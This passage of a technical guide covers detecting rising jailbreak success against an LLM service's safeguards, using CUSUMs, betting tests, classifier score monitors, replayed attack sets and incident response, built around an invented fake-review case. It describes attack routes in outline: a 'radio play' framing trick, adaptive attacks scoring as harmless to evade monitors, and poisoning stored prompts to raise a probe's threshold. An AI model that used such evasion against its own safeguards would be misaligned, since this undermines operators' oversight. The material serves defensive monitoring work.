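An operator can also run a CUSUM on the bypass ratio, using Lindon and Malek's idea of recording where each success comes from. If b doubles, production's share of successes rises from 83.2% to 90.8%. Each production success then adds 0.088 to the total, and each relaxed-arm success subtracts 0.605. With a threshold of 5, Wald's approximation gives a detection delay of about four days and a false alarm about every 210 days. This CUSUM does not respond when attacks improve only against the shared layers,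 so an alarm points to the output classifier.

Running several tests produces more false alarms. An operator running all three CUSUMs should expect a false alarm roughly every 100 days, even if each attempt comes from a different attacker.

### When one attacker sets off the alarm

A single successful attacker may be enough to take the CUSUM from zero past its threshold. For example, if an attacker in the relaxed arm makes 20 attempts in one sitting and succeeds 17 times, that is 14 more successes than failures, which is enough to cross the threshold.

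Such attackers needn't be rare. If one attacker's attempts have the earlier correlation of 0.3, and individual success rates follow a beta distribution, a common model for rates that vary between people, then about one attacker in ten would succeed at least 17 times out of 20. The relaxed arm gets a new attacker every two days, so false alarms would come about every three weeks instead of every 284 days. In production, 12 successes in quick succession are enough to trigger an alarm. With 50 attackers a day, the same model gives a false alarm about every four days instead of every 590.

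The operator can divide each step by the design effect, 6.7 in this example, so that ten linked attempts count as about 1.5 independent ones. If the operator also lowers the threshold to bring false alarms back to about one every 284 days, detecting the rise from 0.40 to 0.60 in the relaxed arm takes roughly three weeks instead of 5.5 days.

Staff can set the threshold more reliably using data from the operator's own quiet months, when nothing changed. They draw whole attackers at random from those months, as in the bootstrap described earlier, and join their attempts, in order, into hundreds of artificial months. They then choose a threshold that few of the artificial months reach. This only works if nothing really changed in the quiet months and they included enough attackers.

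### Betting against the baseline

Betting-based tests provide a stronger guarantee than a CUSUM. Imagine someone who starts with £1 and bets that attacks in the relaxed arm will succeed more than 40% of the time. Before each attempt, they choose a stake λ. Their money is then multiplied by

1 + λ(x − 0.40),

where x is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a stake of 0.5, a success multiplies the money by 1.3 and a failure by 0.8. If the success rate really is 40%, the average multiplier is 0.4 × 1.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1, so the bet is fair. By a result called Ville's inequality, someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, however long they play. The operator can therefore use £20 as its alarm and check after every attempt. (Lindon and Malek's Bayes factor works like the bettor's money, which is why it also has a limit of 20.)

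If the true rate rises to 60% on the first day, the bettor's money will typically reach £20 after about 44 attempts, or 4.4 days. But if the rate stays at 40% for 60 days before rising, the bettor will have only about £0.00000003 left, and reaching £20 would take another 30 days.

The CUSUM avoids this by topping the bettor up to £1 whenever they have less. With the best stake for a rise to 60%, a success multiplies the money by 1.5 and a failure by two-thirds. The logarithms of these multipliers are +0.405 and −0.405, the same steps as before. The top-ups speed up the detection of late changes but break the guarantee, because a bettor who is topped up indefinitely will eventually reach any sum by luck.

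Leong tried a compromise on the scores that safety classifiers give to requests. A new bet starts with every request, and 50 run at once, each with a higher limit to allow for the number of bets. For each of four classifiers, at most 1% of 200 unchanged streams produced a false alarm. Leong doesn't claim a guarantee for longer periods, and the method was often poor at detecting gradual changes. When 20% of requests came from a shifted group, it detected the shift in 13% of trials with the classifier Llama Guard, while an ordinary moving-window test detected it in 97%.

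Fair bets also require an accurate baseline. In one of Leong's simulations, a test with a 5% limit gave false alarms in 0.0–0.8% of streams when it used the true average, and in 1.0–4.5% when it used an average estimated from 500 scores. The error in the estimate would have more time to build up over a stream longer than the simulated 500 requests. Linked attempts also make the bets unfair, because after an attacker's first success, their next attempt has a better than 40% chance of succeeding.

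### Monitoring scores without labels

An operator can't run any of the tests on success rates until someone grades the attacks. A classifier's scores are available immediately, so the operator can instead check whether their distribution has changed. The usual measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 90% of past requests scored below 0.2 but only 60% of the latest 100 did, the statistic is at least 0.30.

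Leong tested such a monitor on two small classifiers and two much larger ones. Each stream contained 500 harmless requests followed by 300 from a shifted group, such as reworded harmful requests, known jailbreaks or prompts with computer-generated suffixes. The test covered 800 cases, with 20 random repetitions for each combination of the four classifiers, five kinds of shift and two window lengths. To set each alarm threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without a shift and chose a value that only a few of them exceeded.

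The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cases (86.8%), where success meant raising an alarm after the shift began and staying silent on a matching stream without a shift. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 shifted streams, so the other 106 cases failed because of false alarms. With a window of 100 requests, the average delay was 39.7 requests.

The detection delay depended heavily on the combination of classifier and shift. A shift to reworded attacks took 28 requests to detect with the small classifier DeBERTa and 86 with the larger ShieldGemma. The order reversed for computer-generated suffixes, which took 37 requests with DeBERTa and 28 with ShieldGemma. An operator therefore can't assume that a monitor tuned for one classifier will work as well on another.

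Ordinary traffic is also more varied than a test set. When Leong mixed in harmless requests for code, creative writing and general conversation, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on this mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The false-alarm rate of a CUSUM on the scores barely changed in one run and rose to 100% in the other.

The main limitation is that Leong compared harmless requests with mostly harmful ones, so the classifier's scores changed because the requests did. The alarm could have gone off even if the classifier had handled both groups perfectly. The study measured how quickly the monitor detected a constructed change in scores, not whether it could detect a classifier becoming less accurate.

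Leong tested the monitor in 40 runs using 22 attacks that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier, and it missed 38 times. Most of these attacks scored about 0.01, the same as harmless requests, so the monitor had almost nothing to detect. An adaptive attacker who learns to pass a classifier aims for such scores.

Attacks are also a tiny part of real traffic. In another simulation, the monitor detected the shift four times out of five only when at least 20% of requests came from the shifted group. A CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 requests. If the fake-review service handles a million conversations a day and 1,000 contain attacks, the share is 0.1%. The operator would therefore have to monitor the scores of suspected attacks separately, and would then depend on the detector that picks them out.

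### Disagreement between two classifiers

Leong's second classifier caught 37 of 49 inputs missed by the first, DeBERTa, while another classifier caught 46. All 49 inputs had computer-generated suffixes designed to get past DeBERTa. Two additional classifiers together caught 48, and adding a third caught no more. Random suffixes of the same length rarely made the classifiers disagree, so the additional classifiers weren't simply flagging gibberish.

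The results were worse when the attacker could tune the input against both classifiers. In 11 of 20 tests, both ended up scoring the input as safe. In some of those tests, one classifier had been wrong from the start. Of the 13 inputs that both had first judged harmful, the attacker fooled both on 6.

People who ask for fake reviews probably use clever wording more often than computer-generated suffixes, and there is little evidence about how well disagreement works against such wording. When Leong had a language model repeatedly reword 30 harmful requests, only one got past DeBERTa. A second model caught it, but one case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate.

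False alarms make individual disagreements hard to use. Leong set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary inputs would exceed it, which would mean about 50,000 disagreements a day on a service with a million daily conversations. A language model used as the second classifier flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, or about 7,000 a day at the same volume. The operator is better off looking for a lasting rise in daily disagreements among suspected attacks and having people read a sample when one occurs.

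### Which signals to run

In *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework*, Schultzberg and Ankargren advise choosing a test partly by whether data arrive in batches or continuously. Human grades usually arrive in daily batches, so a test that can raise an alarm after every attempt saves at most a few hours, which matters less than choosing a threshold that accounts for linked attempts.

The fake-review service could sensibly run a CUSUM on production's success rate, another on the source of successes, and a daily check of the traffic split. A CUSUM on the relaxed arm is worth adding if the operator wants early warning of stronger attacks and can wait about three weeks for it. Score monitoring and disagreement can help staff decide what to read first, but neither measures whether attacks succeed.

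The speeds in the table assume independent attempts, except where it gives both figures.

| Signal | Data needed | Speed in the examples | Guarantee | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-time test on the source of successes | Graded successes in both arms | 6 days for b to double, or 20 after 60 quiet days | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, if the baseline is exact | A rise in both rates by the same factor |
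| CUSUM on production's success rate | Graded attempts in production | About 1 day for a doubling | A long average time between false alarms | Which layer has weakened |
| CUSUM on the relaxed arm's success rate | Graded attempts in the relaxed arm | 5.5 days for a rise from 40% to 60%, or about 3 weeks with linked attempts | A long average time between false alarms | Attacks that pass only the missing layer |
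| CUSUM on the source of successes | Graded successes in both arms | About 4 days for b to double | A long average time between false alarms | A rise in both rates by the same factor |
| Traffic-split test | Counts of accounts and attempts | About 2 days if attempts in the relaxed arm double | At most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm | Any change in how often attacks succeed |
| Score-distribution monitor | One classifier's scores | About 40 requests, if every request changes | None beyond calibration on past traffic | Attacks that score as harmless |
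| Disagreement between classifiers | Two classifiers' scores | Immediate for one request, longer for a trend | None beyond calibration on past traffic | Attacks that fool both classifiers |

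## Confirming an alarm and responding to it

When a CUSUM crosses its threshold, the operator knows a measured rate has probably changed, but not why. The pattern of the two rates narrows down the cause, but a broken log, a new model version or a changed grader can produce the same patterns as an attacker. The operator should rule out its own mistakes first, because those checks are quick and an undetected mistake would make the later checks unreliable.

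### Checking the experiment

Staff should first check the traffic split and the logs. If a software fault cuts the relaxed arm from 1% of traffic to 0.5%, production's share of all successes rises from 83.2% to 90.9%, about as much as if the bypass ratio had doubled. The CUSUM on the source of successes can't distinguish the two, so staff should count the accounts in each arm, which takes a minute. They should also check how the attempts split between the arms, and look for missing hours, duplicate records and a classifier that has stopped recording its flags.

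Next, they list everything the operator changed in the weeks before the rise, including the model, its hidden instructions, the classifiers and their thresholds, the detector and the grader. A new model can raise attack success rates as well as lower them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried the same two attack methods on two versions of Anthropic's Fable model, and the attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Developers also loosen defences on purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives.

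A change made after the rise began can't have caused it, so comparing dates shortens the list.

### Replaying a fixed set of old attacks

To find out whether any of the listed changes mattered, the operator replays a fixed set of old attacks through both stacks, without showing anyone the replies. The attacks are the same as before, so if their success rate has changed by more than chance would explain, the system has changed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives a small example with a harmless question. Just after the launch, Fable 5's safety filter handed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. When asked again soon afterwards, Fable 5 answered normally.

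A random sample of attempts from production would make a poor replay set, because only about 10 in 500 would succeed and a count that small varies a lot by chance. The operator could instead choose 400 attacks, of which about 100 succeed against the full stack and about 300 succeed without the output classifier. It should take the baseline from a first replay, not from the attacks' results on arrival. An attack that works one time in five may enter the set because it worked once, then fail in four replays out of five, which would look like an improvement in the defences. Weekly replays in quiet months show how much the totals normally vary.

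The set has to stay private, even from the people who train the classifier. A classifier trained on these 400 attacks would learn to block them but might still miss similar ones. As models improve, most of the old attacks will stop working, so the operator should occasionally add a new batch with its own baseline.

### Regrading, counting attackers and going back a version

The operator should grade these replays with a saved copy of the old grader, so that a change in the grader isn't mistaken for a change in the defences. To test the grader itself, the operator can regrade replies from a quiet period with the current version and compare the results with the original grades. Nguyen and colleagues recommend storing the grader's model version, instructions, settings, score-extraction code and success threshold. They warn that a grader's validation doesn't automatically carry over when its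 model changes.

The success rate may also fall because the grader can't read a disguise. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) lists this as one possible reason for low success rates with disguised requests, but its results can't confirm it. Regrading won't help if neither the old nor the new grader can read the disguise, so people have to decode a sample.

If the system and the grader haven't changed, staff look at who is succeeding. They group successes by linked accounts and recalculate the rate without the largest groups. If the rise disappears, it came from a few attackers, or perhaps from a university team testing the service. If a technique has been publicised, many unrelated accounts start using similar wording within a few days. Staff can search for the wording online, but finding nothing proves little. According to The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very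 effective*, people share some jailbreaks widely and hoard others so that companies won't fix them.

Finally, the operator replays the recent attacks against the configuration that was live before the rise. This can reveal a weakness that the fixed set misses, as when an update makes the classifier worse at recognising a kind of wording no old attack uses. If the recent attacks work equally well against both configurations, the update didn't cause the rise. If they fail against the earlier one, either the update introduced a weakness or attackers have tuned their attacks to the current version. In both cases, restoring the earlier configuration would stop these attacks for now.

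This check requires a working copy of the earlier configuration. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco's platform keeps several previous versions of its detection rules available. It also stores the scores from unchanged components, so staff can change one part and rescan a large collection of prompts quickly and with little computation.

### Drift without an attacker

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, show how updating a model can disable a defence even when the defence itself is unchanged. They trained probes on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, to score each prompt using the model's internal activity. They set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. Then they replaced the underlying model with a later version, kept the same probe and threshold, and measured again. They tested 16 updates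 to publicly available models, two of them on two datasets, for a total of 18 cases.

In 10 cases, the share of harmless prompts that the probe flagged at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In one case, a Mistral model's update from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe became too permissive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The other seven cases stayed between half and double the original rate.

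A common check on a classifier measures how often a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. This measure changed by at most 0.0058 in each of the 18 cases, so it revealed no problem. The updates had mostly shifted and stretched the whole range of scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the prompts stay in the same order, but more of them cross a fixed threshold.

Suppose the Mistral probe had been the layer missing from a relaxed arm, and live attacks had resembled the test prompts. The bypass ratio would have risen from about 0.26 to 0.64, and the operator would probably have blamed attackers. In the worst case for false positives, the probe also caught more harmful prompts (79.1% instead of 39.6%), so the ratio would have fallen from about 0.60 to 0.21. To an operator watching only the ratio, the defences would have seemed to improve, while the service rejected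 15% of harmless requests. The fixed set should therefore contain ordinary requests as well as attacks.

Shire and Kim tested a simple check of this kind. It estimates how many stored harmless prompts exceed the threshold after an update, using the mean and spread of their scores before and after it. Across 156 combinations of update and model layer, the check flagged 91.8% of those where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the rest. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test flagged slightly more of the affected combinations but cleared only 54.3% of the others, because it reacts to any change in the scores, even a harmless one.

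In the nine cases where the researchers tried it, setting a new threshold with 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 1% without new labels, but it didn't always restore detection to its old level. It also gave attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. When the researchers put ten well-chosen harmful prompts among the 1,000, the new threshold was so high that the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

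They also simulated an attacker who controlled the update and weakened detection of one category of harm. In three of five runs for one category, neither the ranking check nor the score check detected the attack. Testing on a private set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category detected it in all three. This is good evidence for keeping a fixed set of attacks, but the researchers designed that test after seeing the attack, and no attacker tried to evade it.

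The models were fairly small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and only one case became too permissive, so the study doesn't show how often that happens. The Mistral update also changed the model's configuration. A developer that retrains or recalibrates its probes for every release would avoid much of the problem.

### A real alarm

The following alarm is invented, like the rest of the fake-review example. Production's success rate rises from 2% to 5% on a Monday. The operator's CUSUM is set to detect a rise to 4%, with each step divided by the design effect of 6.7. It reaches its threshold of 8 on Thursday. By then, production has had 198 successes in 3,960 attempts, compared with about 79 expected at the 2% rate. The relaxed arm has had 16 successes in 40 attempts, which is its usual 40%.

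| Check | Result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic split and logs | The relaxed arm has 1% of accounts and 1% of attempts, and no records are missing | A faulty split, or attackers moving to the relaxed arm |
| The operator's own changes | The model got new hidden instructions five days before the rise | Nothing yet |
| Fixed set of 400 old attacks | 104 succeed against the full stack (normally 91 to 110), and 297 without the output classifier (normally 288 to 311) | A general weakening of the defences |
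| Regrading 1,000 old replies | 29 successes, compared with 28 originally | A changed grader |
| Linked accounts | Without the three most successful groups, the rate is still 4.3% | A few busy attackers |
| Recent attacks with the old instructions | 126 of 600 succeed, compared with 131 when they were live | The new instructions |

The 600 attacks in the last row all use the same trick, which is to ask for the review as lines in a radio play. They come from 30 unrelated groups of accounts and succeed 22% of the time, while all other attempts still succeed 2% of the time. Staff find the trick in a forum post from the Sunday before the rise.

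The relaxed arm's 40 attempts came from only two attackers, so they are weak evidence that attacks against the other layers haven't become stronger. Staff therefore grade the replies the model originally wrote to production's attempts, including replies the output classifier blocked. Of these 3,960 replies, 1,584 are usable, which is again 40%. The bypass ratio has risen from 0.05 to 0.125, and on Friday staff conclude that attackers have learned to pass the output classifier.

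### A false alarm

A few months later, the attack success rate in production appears to rise from 2.8% to 4.7%, according to the machine grades. In the relaxed arm it barely changes, from 36.6% to 37.8%. This again looks like attackers getting past the output classifier.

The traffic split is normal, but the list of changes includes an update to the grader's model on the day of the rise. The fixed set gives its usual results when staff grade it with the saved copy of the old grader. Staff then use the new grader to regrade 5,000 of production's replies from a quiet fortnight. It counts the same 139 successes as the old grader, plus 98 more. People read the extra 98 and find only templates full of blanks and essays about how fake reviews work, none of which meets the definition of a success.

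The attackers haven't changed. The operator restores the old grader, regrades the affected days and restarts the CUSUM. Retraining the output classifier on those 98 replies would have taught it to block harmless essays.

### Matching the response to the cause

| Verdict | First response | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the split, logs or grader | Close the relaxed arm until staff fix the fault | Some days of data are lost |
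| The operator's own update weakened a layer | Restore the earlier version, or set a new threshold | The earlier version's faults return |
| A few linked accounts | Block all of them at once | The attackers may open new ones |
| A new trick passes the layer under test | Block the trick with a narrow rule, then retrain the layer | Honest users may use the same wording |
| Attacks are stronger against the shared layers | Restrict the capability while retraining the model | Honest users lose it too |
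| Attackers have found the relaxed arm | Close it | The comparison ends |

To restrict a capability used for fake reviews, the operator might stop accounts less than a week old from asking for product reviews. The operator should tell users about such a limit. Anthropic planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the people affected, and estimated that this would involve about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company made the restriction visible and apologised (Fortune, 2026).

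The operator should also warn shops where the reviews may have appeared, and perhaps other AI developers. It is harder to decide how much detail to include, because recipients may reuse the attack. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied an online game in which players protected accounts with instructions to a language model and attacked each other's accounts. Players could read every attack they received. Of the attacks that beat them, they used 10.0% against somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks they hadn't received. Most of this reuse came from players who were already attacking others. The paper suggests describing the technique without giving the full text, but doesn't test whether this works. Describing the radio-play trick gives away almost all of it, so the operator should probably share the description privately.

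### How fast a patch can arrive

In the real alarm, each day of delay allows about 30 extra successful attacks. Cisco responds to new attacks with signatures like those used in intrusion detection. It can release these quickly, whereas updating its machine-learning detectors takes several days to weeks. Before releasing a signature, staff scan all stored prompts with it and examine what it would newly block. In this case, the scan would show how many honest playwrights a rule against radio plays would affect.

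Retraining can start from a few real jailbreaks if a language model generates many variants of them. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested defences that learn this way. More variants generally improved these defences, and the one that retrained a guard model benefited most.

A quick patch may only partly work. In the game that Chen and colleagues studied, victims came back within a week after only 27% of successful attacks. In those cases, the victim had changed their defence within an hour of the attack 32% of the time and within a week 78% of the time. Similar attacks succeeded 52% of the time before the change and 22% after it, while their success against other players hardly changed. The exact text of the original attack still worked 36% of the time after the change. These were amateur defences, mostly on GPT-3.5, so a professional operator would probably do better, but it should still replay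 the original attack and some variants before it considers the gap closed.

In the best-documented recent case at a large developer, the response took nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, on 12 June. The government was concerned about a reported jailbreak. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Access returned on 1 July. The 19 days include the government's decision and the technical work, so the patch itself may have taken less time.

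An operator that builds on another company's model may wait much longer for a fix. In June 2025, *Whisper Leak* (2025) began reporting a privacy weakness to 28 AI providers. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, but others declined to fix it or never replied. Ordinary software is fixed no faster. In a sample of 1,417 security advisories, *SoK* (2026) found that the median time from report to fix was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

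### Who may decide

The person on duty should be able to close the relaxed arm or restore a tested earlier version at once, without asking anyone. Both steps are easy to reverse, and the checks can continue with logs and replay. Reopening the arm should need a manager's approval. Restricting a capability affects honest customers, so the head of the product should decide within hours. The company's leadership should decide whether to suspend a whole model, and should agree in advance on what would justify it. Some plans also set deadlines, such as the 24-hour patching cycle in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

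The company may not get to make the decision itself. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* quotes Anthropic's objection that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. This objection is fair for jailbreaks that produce fake reviews, but weaker for dangerous capabilities, where a narrow jailbreak can still do great harm. The worst credible result is therefore a better basis for the decision than the number of requests the jailbreak works on.

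### After the fix

After a successful response, the operator needs a new baseline. Suppose the retrained classifier lowers attackers' success rate in production to 1%. A CUSUM still set to detect a rise from 2% to 4% would almost certainly miss a later doubling from 1% to 2%. But a fortnight of live data would only place the new rate between about 0.6% and 1.4%, given how much attackers' attempts resemble each other. Attackers may also adapt during that fortnight, and the new baseline would then include their progress.

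Replay can provide a baseline on the day of release. The operator runs the past month's attempts through the new stack, leaving out attackers whose attempts it used for training, and measures the share that would succeed. This predicts the live success rate if attackers don't react to the fix. If the prediction is 1% and the rate in production soon reaches 2%, attackers have probably found a way round the new classifier. The operator should also replay the fixed set to record its new normal results, and add some radio-play attacks to it in case a later update lets them through again.

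The attacks that still succeed will look unfamiliar, partly because the fix has removed the familiar ones, as in Stripe's mistaken diagnosis. Some attackers will also have changed their methods, since they can tell from a sudden run of blocks that the old wording no longer works. They may next frame their requests as a stage play or a film script, so staff should read more of the suspected attacks than usual in the first weeks after the fix. If the operator still needs a relaxed arm after that, it should draw a new group of accounts, because attackers may have learned which of the old accounts had weaker defences.
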